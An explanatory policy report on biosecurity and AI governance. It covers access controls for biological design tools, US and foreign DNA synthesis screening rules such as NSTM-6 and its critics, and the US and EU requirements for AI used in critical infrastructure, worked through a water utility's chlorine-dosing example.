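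Later the laboratory wants its own copy of the model to adapt to its data. The developer now asks for details of the project, such as the grant documents and evidence that the university oversees the work, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. The scientist signs a licence that forbids passing the model on. Alternatively, the developer can let her team work with the weights on a protected system that doesn't allow downloads. To make one of its designs, the team has to order DNA, and the supplier may run its own checks.

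A good scientist could fail some of these checks. A researcher at a new institute in a poorer country may have few publications and no well-known employer, and several of the experts NTI interviewed worried about this. Carter and Butchello suggest accepting a reasonable explanation in place of formal credentials, and one interviewee wanted a person, not software, to make the decision. Accepting explanations is fairer, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest applicant to get through with a made-up story. None of these checks can do much about a legitimate scientist who intends harm.

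The checks also take work, and small academic teams build many of these tools. A team of three can't keep phoning applicants for ten years after its funding runs out. Even the simple registration NTI suggests at level 2 could be hard to maintain where staff turnover is high. Many journals and funders also require authors to share code and data openly, so a team that restricts its tool may have trouble publishing.

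Carter and Butchello propose shared platforms that would host tools and check users for many developers, with funders offering free or cheap computing to teams that follow the rules. This looks more realistic than asking every laboratory to vet users itself. But platforms are expensive, and users have to trust whoever runs them. Foreign scientists might avoid one run by the US government, and one interviewee said some researchers fear that revealing their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

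Companies already manage access to their tools, partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3 but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Managed access is therefore technically feasible, at least for a company that has the staff to run it and already wants to protect its product.

### What the law requires today

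US law requires very little of this. The main recent document, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review projects that might meet this definition. Violators can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years.

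Because the policy does not restrict most purely computational work, the vaccine laboratory could train a model on a dangerous virus and design variants on a computer. The restrictions would apply once a proposal included plans to make one of those variants. A review should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 if the work is critical to national security or responds to a declared emergency, which partly addresses the worry about outbreaks.

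Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the administration chose to monitor AI in this field without banning its use. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to follow developments, but the policy does not let the group approve or block tools.

The policy may still limit the supply of sensitive data. Many experiments that would produce BDL-4 data involve enhanced variants, so they would need review or lose federal support. Reviewers can expect a project to have safeguards including strong cybersecurity and controls on sharing information. Institutions without federal life-science funding are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, although not doing so could count against them if they apply for it later.

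Other US duties apply later in the process. The November policy on synthetic DNA applies to suppliers and federally funded buyers, and export controls can cover some unpublished databases that researchers share abroad. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a hackathon project, compared 18 US and British policy instruments with the risks of protein design tools and likewise found that the instruments mostly take effect after a model has produced its output.

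Britain may go further. *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi*, an August 2026 report in the Singapore newspaper Berita Harian, describes British plans to tighten the use of AI in gene-production technology so that people can't misuse it to make biological weapons. These plans don't yet oblige developers to do anything.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce biological risks, but only for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Training Evo 2 took about a fifth of that. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat models as general-purpose mainly if they can generate language, images or video, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. A typical protein design tool would therefore probably not be covered.

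GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable discretion even where the duty applies. They use different methods and baselines, so regulators struggle to compare their results. They pay less consistent attention to how a model's risk changes when they offer it through a trusted-access programme, although checking users is also central to NTI's proposal for design tools.

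## What must DNA suppliers check before they fill an order?

Much AI biosecurity policy concerns the companies that make DNA to order, because a digital design can't hurt anyone until it becomes physical material. These companies are also easier to regulate than design tools, which people can copy and alter. A supplier can check an order at any point before shipping it, and doesn't need to know whether the customer used an AI model to produce the design.

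Concern about mail-order DNA is older than AI design tools. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and by the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes US practice since then as a series of reactions by government and industry.

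### From order to shipment

Suppose a university laboratory is developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus and orders the gene for one of the virus's surface proteins. The supplier first confirms that the scientist and the university exist and that the delivery address belongs to the university. It also checks their names against government lists of people and organisations it may not sell to. Suppliers call this "know your customer", a term banks also use.

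Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms and toxins. It divides the order into stretches, called windows, and looks for the closest match to each one. It can compare the protein that the DNA encodes as well as the DNA itself. Rutgers explained to its researchers that, under the US government's 2024 framework, a stretch was a sequence of concern if its best match belonged to an agent or toxin on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism had the same stretch.

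That exception is important because related organisms share much of their DNA. A dangerous bacterium has many of the same genes for everyday functions as its harmless relatives, and a supplier that flagged all of them would have little time to examine the orders that could be dangerous. Suppliers could also exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

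The software flags the vaccine laboratory's order because the sequence's closest match is a listed virus. A reviewer trained in biology then checks what the sequence does and whether the order makes sense for this customer. The reviewer may ask the laboratory about its project, or ask the university's biosafety officer to confirm it. Here the explanation is easy to verify, so the supplier makes the gene.

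If a customer can't explain an order, or the explanation doesn't fit the sequence, the supplier should refuse the order and report it to the authorities, such as the FBI in the United States. The supplier keeps a record whether or not it makes the DNA. Investigators may need that record years later, for instance to find out who bought DNA that has turned up in an outbreak.

Suppliers can buy most of these checks as a service. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) describes screening firms that do all the sequence and customer checks, while some suppliers prefer to do part of the work themselves. The software is generally fairly cheap, but reviewing flagged orders can cost more because it usually takes highly skilled people.

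### Why most flags are false alarms

The amount of reviewing depends mostly on how often the software flags harmless orders. Suppose suppliers receive one million orders, ten of which are malicious, and the software flags 95% of the malicious orders and 1% of the others. Suppliers would then have to review about 10,000 harmless orders to find nine or ten malicious ones.

- Malicious orders flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
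- Harmless orders flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flags that are real: 9.5 ÷ 10,009 ≈ 0.00095, or about one in a thousand

The software in this example classifies about 99% of orders correctly, yet nearly every flag concerns an innocent customer because innocent customers are so much more common. The figure of ten malicious orders is made up, and the true number may well be lower, which would make an even smaller share of flags real. Catching more malicious orders would barely help the reviewers, because even if the software caught all ten, only about one flag in a thousand would be real. Reducing false flags would help more. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless orders instead of 1%, about one flag in a hundred would be real.

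A flag is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, but it is a reason to look at the customer more closely. Suppose reviewers clear 99% of the innocent customers but also clear a fifth of the malicious orders because they believe the cover stories. That leaves about 100 harmless orders and seven or eight malicious ones, so roughly one in fourteen of the remaining orders is malicious. Police could investigate about 108 orders, but they could hardly investigate 10,000.

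Checking 10,000 flags at an hour each would take about five people working full time for a year. At $100 an hour, that comes to $1 million, or a dollar for each of the million orders. This is a small cost for the industry as a whole, but a supplier that specialises in virus research will get far more flags per order than one that mostly sells DNA for routine tests. Scientists doing legitimate work will also wait longer for their materials.

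### Can the software recognise AI designs?

CSIS expects screening based on lists of known agents to miss more and more AI-generated sequences over time. The main public test of this worry is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025 by Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers. They used open-source AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, producing more than 70,000 variants, all only on a computer. They then ran these through four screening programs of the kind that DNA suppliers use.

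The programs recognised the natural proteins well but were much less reliable with the redesigned ones. Two of the four caught most of the variants, another had mixed results, and the weakest let most of them through. Before publishing, Wittmann and colleagues worked with the developers, who updated three of the four programs. The programs then detected on average 97% of the variants that computer models rated most likely to keep the original protein's function.

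Nobody made any of the 70,000 variants, and many would probably not have worked, so the alarming detection rates before the update don't show what share of working toxins the software would have missed. The 97% may be too reassuring, because it depends on computer predictions of which variants were likely to work. Wittmann and colleagues also tested only the software. A real supplier would check the customer too, and could refuse an order that the software had missed.

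The study tested variants of known proteins, which screening software can compare with the originals. The results are less informative about proteins with no known relative, which would be harder to recognise but are also harder to design. The team posted an early version of its paper in December 2024, so the design tools it used are at least two years old. The study is probably most useful as a precedent for how researchers can handle a weakness they find. The team told the companies that could fix it and kept the most sensitive data out of the public paper. Vetted researchers can ask an independent biosecurity organisation for access to that data.

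Such repairs will have to continue as design tools improve. CSIS wants the government to plan for screening software that uses AI to recognise new and altered sequences. Watermarks could also help, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents SynthID Bio as a way for suppliers to be more confident about what they ship. However, a supplier couldn't treat a missing watermark as suspicious, since most DNA orders don't involve a watermarking tool.

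### What the November 2026 policy requires

The White House's national policy of November 5, 2026, numbered NSTM-6, relies on outside verification of suppliers' screening. Recipients of federal life-science funding and their subrecipients, such as a partner university that gets part of a grant, must buy only from certified companies, which the policy calls Adherent Suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the clearest summary of the policy.

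To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) to a screener whose system NIST has verified. Fifty nucleotides can encode only about 16 amino acids, far fewer than most proteins have, so the rule covers fragments of genes as well as whole ones. Even at this length, a false alarm is more likely to come from ordinary biology that a harmless order shares with a dangerous organism than from coincidence, because there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of 50 letters. Shorter sequences give the software less context for telling shared biology from a real hazard, so a lower threshold tends to require more review.

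The supplier also has to verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. These records include dealings with customers as well as screening results, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance. Manufacturers, DNA providers and outside vendors can meet the requirements jointly, so a small supplier can hire a screening firm. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish a list of Adherent Suppliers.

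Benchtop machines need a different check because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without placing an order. Under NSTM-6, a certified machine must not run any job until a verified screener has authorised it. NTI notes that some offline use is possible, but only under conditions that NIST has verified.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

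Much of this builds on the framework the Biden administration released in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, confirms that following the framework was already a condition of federal life-science funding. The framework also covered benchtop synthesis machines. The main changes are in who checks that the screening works and what happens when someone breaks the rules.

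| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stretch screened | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Screening software | Chosen by the supplier, using NIST standards where available | Verified by NIST |
| Evidence of compliance | Mainly the supplier's own public statement | NIST verification and a government list of suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Rules covered their sale | Each job also needs a screener's authorisation |
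| Reports to the authorities | From suppliers | From suppliers and directly from screeners |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

The 2024 framework was already due to adopt the 50-nucleotide threshold on October 13, 2026, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Its definition of a sequence of concern was due to widen on the same date to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they didn't come from a regulated agent. The White House replaced the framework about three weeks after that date. The three-year minimum for keeping records comes from *Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, Wayne State University's guide for its researchers.

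Outside verification is a bigger change, because a supplier that judges its own screening has a reason to be lenient. It loses a sale when it refuses an order, and it pays for the reviewer's time either way. Direct reports from screeners also help, because they stop a supplier from quietly dropping an awkward case. But NTI describes screeners reporting flagged orders and suppliers reporting concerns they can't resolve. If screeners passed on every flag before a person had reviewed it, the FBI would receive a list like the one in the example above, with about a thousand false alarms for each real case. How well reporting works will depend heavily on the procedures and deadlines, which NIST still has to standardise.

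The penalties fall mainly on those who take federal money. A violator can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance relevant to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government and allows damages of up to three times the government's loss. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities may find it safer to require every laboratory, even those with only private funding, to use certified suppliers. A purchasing office would also struggle to apply two sets of rules.

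The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. Until then, the relevant parts of the health department's voluntary 2023 guidance remain in place.

### What the critics say

Three scientists who spoke to *Science* about the policy broadly welcomed it but doubted that it goes far enough. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the magazine's report, includes their comments. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agrees that the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, but finds some of its key wording vague.

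Esvelt's main technical concern is that someone could split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, so that none of them recognises what the customer is making. Verification doesn't solve this problem, because each supplier may screen its own part of the order correctly. A screening firm that works for many suppliers might notice related orders, but it would see a large share of suppliers' and customers' confidential business. The government could also require suppliers to share some information about orders, but this raises similar objections.

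He also points out that the policy binds only federally funded researchers. He hopes that suppliers will respond by screening all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get material. NTI reports that the policy's text "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders" but provides no way to enforce this. Some suppliers will probably screen everyone, because running separate systems for two groups of customers is a nuisance, but a supplier with no federally funded customers doesn't have that reason.

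Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is more concerned that people could avoid synthesis altogether. Scientists can alter existing DNA instead of ordering it made from scratch, and a US policy doesn't apply abroad. The rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, and many older machines remain in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Gronvall sees screening as one necessary measure among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

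The other methods she points to limit what screening can achieve, but don't make it pointless. They generally require a suitable starting organism and more laboratory skill, and most of the novices in the 2025 trial struggled even with harmless materials in stock. Screening probably does most to stop people who must order what they need, and much less to stop a well-equipped state programme.

The remaining criticism is practical. Endy warns that NIST has to do a lot in a short time and may not get the money. According to NTI, the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", so a delay at NIST could leave suppliers without verified screeners. Esvelt expects a large increase in work for institutions' biosafety officers. 王 records no official reply to any of the three. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which gives the government a chance to fix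 weaknesses, but a future president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

### What happens when some suppliers don't screen

A dangerous buyer needs only one careless supplier. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen perfectly, 20% don't screen at all, and a buyer who can't tell them apart tries five at random. The chance that all five screen is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the buyer has about a 67% chance of finding at least one that doesn't. In general, if a share *c* of suppliers screen and the buyer tries *n* of them, that chance is 1 − *c*^*n*.

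| Share of suppliers that screen | One supplier tried | Five tried | Ten tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

About 98% of suppliers would have to screen to keep the chance below 10% that a buyer who tries five suppliers finds one that doesn't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out a less demanding goal for the funder Sentinel Bio. By 2030, the funder wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

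An 80% target is stronger than it looks in the table if suppliers report what they find. A buyer choosing at random has an 80% chance of starting with a supplier that screens. If that supplier flags and reports the order, and the police act before the buyer tries elsewhere, four out of five attempts fail at the start. Without reporting, a refusal only delays the buyer. The reporting rules in NSTM-6 are therefore more valuable than they would be if every supplier already screened.

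However, a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen doesn't have to choose at random, and needs only one such supplier. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to keep bad actors unsure about which companies might let an order through. The government's public list of Adherent Suppliers partly conflicts with this aim. Researchers need the list in order to comply, but it also shows which companies have no certificate. Some of those companies will screen anyway, so the list doesn't reliably identify suppliers that don't. It would reveal almost nothing if the law required every supplier to be on it.

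Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require screening by all suppliers that sell to US customers and check their compliance through audits and adversarial tests, in which testers pose as dangerous customers. It would also order a review of the government's existing powers over biosecurity. The bill broadly resembles NSTM-6 without the funding condition.

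The House bill, H.R. 10197, is newer. It was introduced on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Its official title concerns the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that it too would regulate the trade itself and not just purchases made with federal money. The reference to foreign commerce could matter for exports, because a law that covered only sales to US customers would let an American company ship unscreened DNA abroad.

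NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. It recommends that the merged law cover every provider, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, for sales to both US and foreign customers. Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, while NIST would test screeners, including on AI-designed sequences. A separate bipartisan proposal, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct NIST to develop technical standards. NSTM-6 has since given NIST that task by executive action.

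Major US suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of DNA companies among the signers of a June open letter asking for one. This makes commercial sense because careful companies now compete with others that save money by skipping the checks. But neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, and NTI is aiming for a law early in the next one.

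### Screening rules in other countries

DNA crosses borders easily, so a gap in one country's rules affects other countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) identifies parallel initiatives in the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, but none of the three appears to have a general screening duty in force yet.

The EU has the most ambitious proposal. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad Biotech Act that would require companies selling synthetic DNA and benchtop machines to screen orders and customers. Unlike NSTM-6, it would apply to the whole market, regardless of who funds the buyer. It cannot bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, and they may change it considerably before then.

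Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 that suppliers should check orders and customers. The tighter controls reported in August 2026 are still only plans. New Zealand's initiative affects less trade, but a small country that imports much of its synthetic DNA has to decide whether to rely on foreign suppliers' checks or add its own.

Hopkins expects US rules to spread partly through the market. A British or German company that wants to sell to American universities will have to meet NSTM-6, and may then use the same system for all its customers. This could work faster than a treaty because no other government has to agree. But it gives no incentive to suppliers that don't need American customers, and a buyer trying to avoid US screening would look for those suppliers. Hopkins recommends aligning US requirements with ISO's standards, which would make it easier for a supplier to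 satisfy several governments with one set of checks.

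## What do AI standards for critical infrastructure require?

Suppose a town's water utility, which supplies 20,000 people from a river, wants to use AI to adjust the chlorine it adds at its treatment plant. Germs survive if there is too little chlorine, but too much can irritate people's eyes and stomachs and produces more unwanted by-products. A conventional controller now adds chlorine in proportion to the flow of water, and an operator corrects the ratio after seeing test results. A supplier is offering a model that uses the water's temperature, cloudiness and past readings to predict how much chlorine it will use up. The utility hopes to save chemicals and respond faster after heavy rain, when the river carries more of the organic matter that consumes chlorine.

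An American utility will find plenty of guidance on this purchase, but apparently no binding federal rule written specifically for AI. A European utility and its supplier will probably have binding duties from December 2027. The American guidance and the European law cover many of the same things, such as testing, logs and a way to turn the system off, but the guidance leaves most of the work to the utility, while the law gives most of it to the supplier.

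### NIST's framework and its unfinished profile

The usual starting point in the United States is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the agency released in January 2023 for voluntary use. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A water utility would govern an AI system by deciding who answers for it, perhaps the plant manager. It would map by writing down what the system will do and whom an error could hurt, such as dialysis patients, who are especially vulnerable to chlorine. It would measure by comparing the model's predictions with laboratory samples in different seasons. It would manage by deciding which risks to deal with first and how large an error should make the plant go back to its old controller.

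The framework doesn't supply the numbers, so two utilities could both follow it carefully and one could accept an error that the other would reject. NIST is now revising it and also planning a version, or profile, for infrastructure operators. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note of April 7, Sheh and Stanley (2026) write that the profile should help operators tell suppliers what they need in terms the suppliers can act on. It should also address needs that are stricter in infrastructure than elsewhere, including deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output) and graceful degradation.

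Graceful degradation means that a system loses ability gradually and openly when conditions get worse. If the cloudiness sensor fails, a well-designed dosing model might fall back on a cautious standard dose and call the operator, rather than keep using the last reading as a badly designed one would. One example in the concept note, an optimisation system that alerts its human supervisors in adverse conditions, is close to what the utility wants to buy.

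ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists water among the sectors that the profile will address. But in the concept note, NIST mostly asks operators for examples, problems and existing standards to build on, and it doesn't appear to have published a draft since. NIST has published drafts of two related documents. In December 2025, NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of a separate profile on cybersecurity and AI, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. In September 2026, it released a draft revision of its operational technology guide that adds water and wastewater to the sectors it introduces, and took comments until November 30. A utility that wants to buy an AI system this winter therefore has to assemble its own requirements from several documents, some of them unfinished.

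### Who does what under the DHS framework

In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security issued a voluntary framework recommending how cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector should divide responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure, according to a summary by Alston & Bird.

In the dosing example, the cloud provider would plan backups with the utility so that an outage doesn't stop a critical service. The developer would test the model under normal conditions and a wide range of others, and give the utility enough information to do its own risk assessment. The utility would involve people in decisions that could damage its service, bring in its senior managers and tell the public how it uses AI.

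This division is sensible because the developer knows the model and the utility knows the plant. But the utility can't assess the risk properly without the developer's test results, and the framework gives it no way to require the developer to share them. DHS wrote the framework to complement Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked about two months later. The recommendations were always voluntary, so the revocation removed no obligations, but it left the framework without the policy it was meant to support.

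### CISA's principles before the purchase

The principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 are voluntary, but they are the most detailed guidance for this kind of system. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to first ask whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do. For the town, a better chlorine sensor connected to the existing controller might achieve most of the savings and would be much easier to understand when it broke.

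If the utility still wants the model, the agencies suggest what it should get from the supplier in the contract:

- an explicit description of the AI features, with a list of the software components and where the model runs
- notice if the supplier discovers that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on where the plant's data go and whether the supplier may train on them
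- an option to run the product on site, or without a constant internet connection
- the ability to switch AI features off, under the utility's control

A town of 20,000 has little bargaining power over a large equipment maker, so it may not get everything on this list. It can still use the list as questions to ask suppliers. If a supplier can't explain where its model runs, for example, the utility has a good reason to buy something else.

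The utility can't simply ask for a certificate instead. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly designed for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. They point to several ETSI documents, including one on baseline security requirements for AI, but leave each operator to judge whether these fit its equipment.

### Testing it and connecting it to the plant

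The agencies recommend testing in stages. Engineers first try the system on test equipment, where simple simulations let them work quickly, then on more realistic equipment that includes real hardware but doesn't serve customers. They should test it in the working plant only after that. At this last stage, plants commonly let the model calculate doses for several months while the old controller keeps control of the dosing. The trial should include a storm or two, because a model that works well only in calm weather adds very little to what the plant already has.

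The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and nothing has permanent access back in. This suits a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance, since a person reads the prediction and decides what to do. A dosing system is harder to secure because it has to send its answer back to the plant. The utility could run the model on a computer inside the plant network, which removes the outside connection but leaves the utility to maintain the computer. Or an operator could read the recommended dose and type it in, which is safer but loses some of the speed that made the model attractive.

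### Human control during operation

CISA and its partners want operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. If the dosing model sets a new target every 15 minutes, it makes 96 changes a day, and someone who has to approve them all will soon do so without looking. It makes more sense to apply small changes automatically and require approval for unusual ones. The agencies recommend roughly this when they advise using safety thresholds to bring a person in.

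A simple calculation shows how such thresholds work. The dose has to cover the chlorine that the water uses up, called the demand, and leave some over to protect the water in the pipes, called the residual:

dose = demand + residual

Suppose the utility wants a residual of 1.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L) and the demand is 1.5 mg/L. The right dose is then 2.5 mg/L. The utility sets its old controller to accept any dose from 1.8 to 3.6 mg/L, and to alert an operator if the model's output is outside that range.

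One day a faulty sensor makes the model predict a demand of only 0.2 mg/L, so it outputs a dose of 1.2 mg/L. The real demand is still 1.5 mg/L, so without a limit the chlorine would run out before the water reached anyone. With the limit, the controller stops at 1.8 mg/L and alerts the operator. This leaves a residual of 0.3 mg/L, which is much less than the utility wants but still gives some protection.

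If the same fault happened after a storm, when the real demand was 2.4 mg/L, a dose of 1.8 mg/L would leave no residual. A fixed limit therefore isn't enough. The agencies also recommend comparing the AI's output with other sensors. An independent chlorine meter after the dosing point would reveal the fault in any weather.

The agencies also advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. As with flagged DNA orders, most alarms may be false because real faults are rare. If the utility's software checks the dosing once an hour and gives a false alarm on 0.5% of its checks, it would give about 44 false alarms a year. With two real faults a year, only about one alarm in 23 would be real.

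### Logs, fallback and recovery

Every AI decision should leave a record of the time, the inputs and the output. The agencies add that the logs should identify the AI separately from any person or ordinary machine account. If the dose jumps at 3 a.m., an investigator can then tell whether the model, the night operator or an intruder using the operator's password changed it.

The utility should decide in advance how bad the results have to get before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Its emergency plans should cover both attacks on the AI and ordinary failures, and explain how to bypass or replace the system. The utility therefore has to keep the old controller working and keep training people to operate it and to check the AI with other instruments or their own senses. A supplier's estimate of the savings may well leave out the cost of this maintenance and training.

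### What the 2026 order and directive add

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives tasks to federal agencies and mostly offers help to everyone else. CISA had 30 days to make cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate, easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse that AI companies and infrastructure operators could choose to join. It would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and prioritize repairs.

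Under the order, developers can also show the government their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. This is also voluntary, and the order rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence for AI models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach".

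It is uncertain how much of this will reach a town utility. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 budget year. The order also leaves out the kind of failure in the chlorine calculation, where a sensor breaks without an attack.

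CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, giving as one reason that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on unpatched systems. MeriTalk reports that CISA's acting director presented the directive as one of several responses to the order. Agencies must rank software flaws by four criteria, which CyberScoop lists as whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, whether the attacker could take control, and whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four.

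The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert, it doesn't apply to federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with those that run agency systems. AFCEA reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to take the same steps.

The ranking would help the water utility because it puts a flaw in a dosing controller that anyone can reach from the internet far ahead of one in an isolated reporting tool. The three-day deadline is less suitable, because a plant with only one dosing controller can't safely install an untested repair in the middle of the day. The plant could disconnect the controller from the internet immediately and install the repair once engineers had tested it.

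### When European law treats the system as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this category a narrow gateway because a system has to meet several conditions, including being intended as a safety component. A model that drafts water bills wouldn't qualify, and the Act's recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity.

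SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger to health, safety or property, or if it has some other purpose but its failure would create such a danger. A chlorine dosing system seems to qualify either way, since chlorine is added to kill germs and a wrong dose can make people ill.

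However, the Act's recitals describe safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A plant can't function properly without dosing, so a supplier could argue that its model is an ordinary part of the process, and that only a separate monitor watching the dose would be a safety component. Oddly, the monitor would then have to meet stricter rules than the system that could poison people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) is a useful sign of how regulators may decide, but it states that it isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. A cautious supplier will therefore assume the model is high-risk.

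### What the supplier and the utility must do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main technical requirements for high-risk systems. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, has to meet them.

| Article | General requirement | For the dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Identify how it could underdose or overdose, including through foreseeable misuse, and test it against limits set in advance |
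| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Train it on storms, cold water and rivers like the customer's |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before sale and keep it current | Record the design and the test results |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Store events that would help to explain a wrong dose |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions | State how accurate it is and when its accuracy falls |
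| 14 | Design it for human oversight | Let an operator understand, override and stop it |
| 15 | Make it accurate, robust and secure | Resist manipulated sensor data, and keep working or fail safely after a fault |

These requirements are general. The Act doesn't specify how accurate a dosing model must be, and European standards bodies are supposed to fill in much of the detail. For infrastructure systems, the supplier normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a weak assessment might go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A breach of these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

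The utility has fewer duties. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent, trained people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies often have to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, but the Act exempts infrastructure systems.

After a serious incident, the utility must inform the supplier, and the supplier must report it to the authorities. The supplier usually has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. No American AI guidance sets comparable deadlines for the supplier, which matters to other towns that use the same model.

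### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review gives the new date for infrastructure systems as December 2, 2027. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the supporting standards weren't ready. McCann FitzGerald finds that the duties have otherwise not changed in substance.

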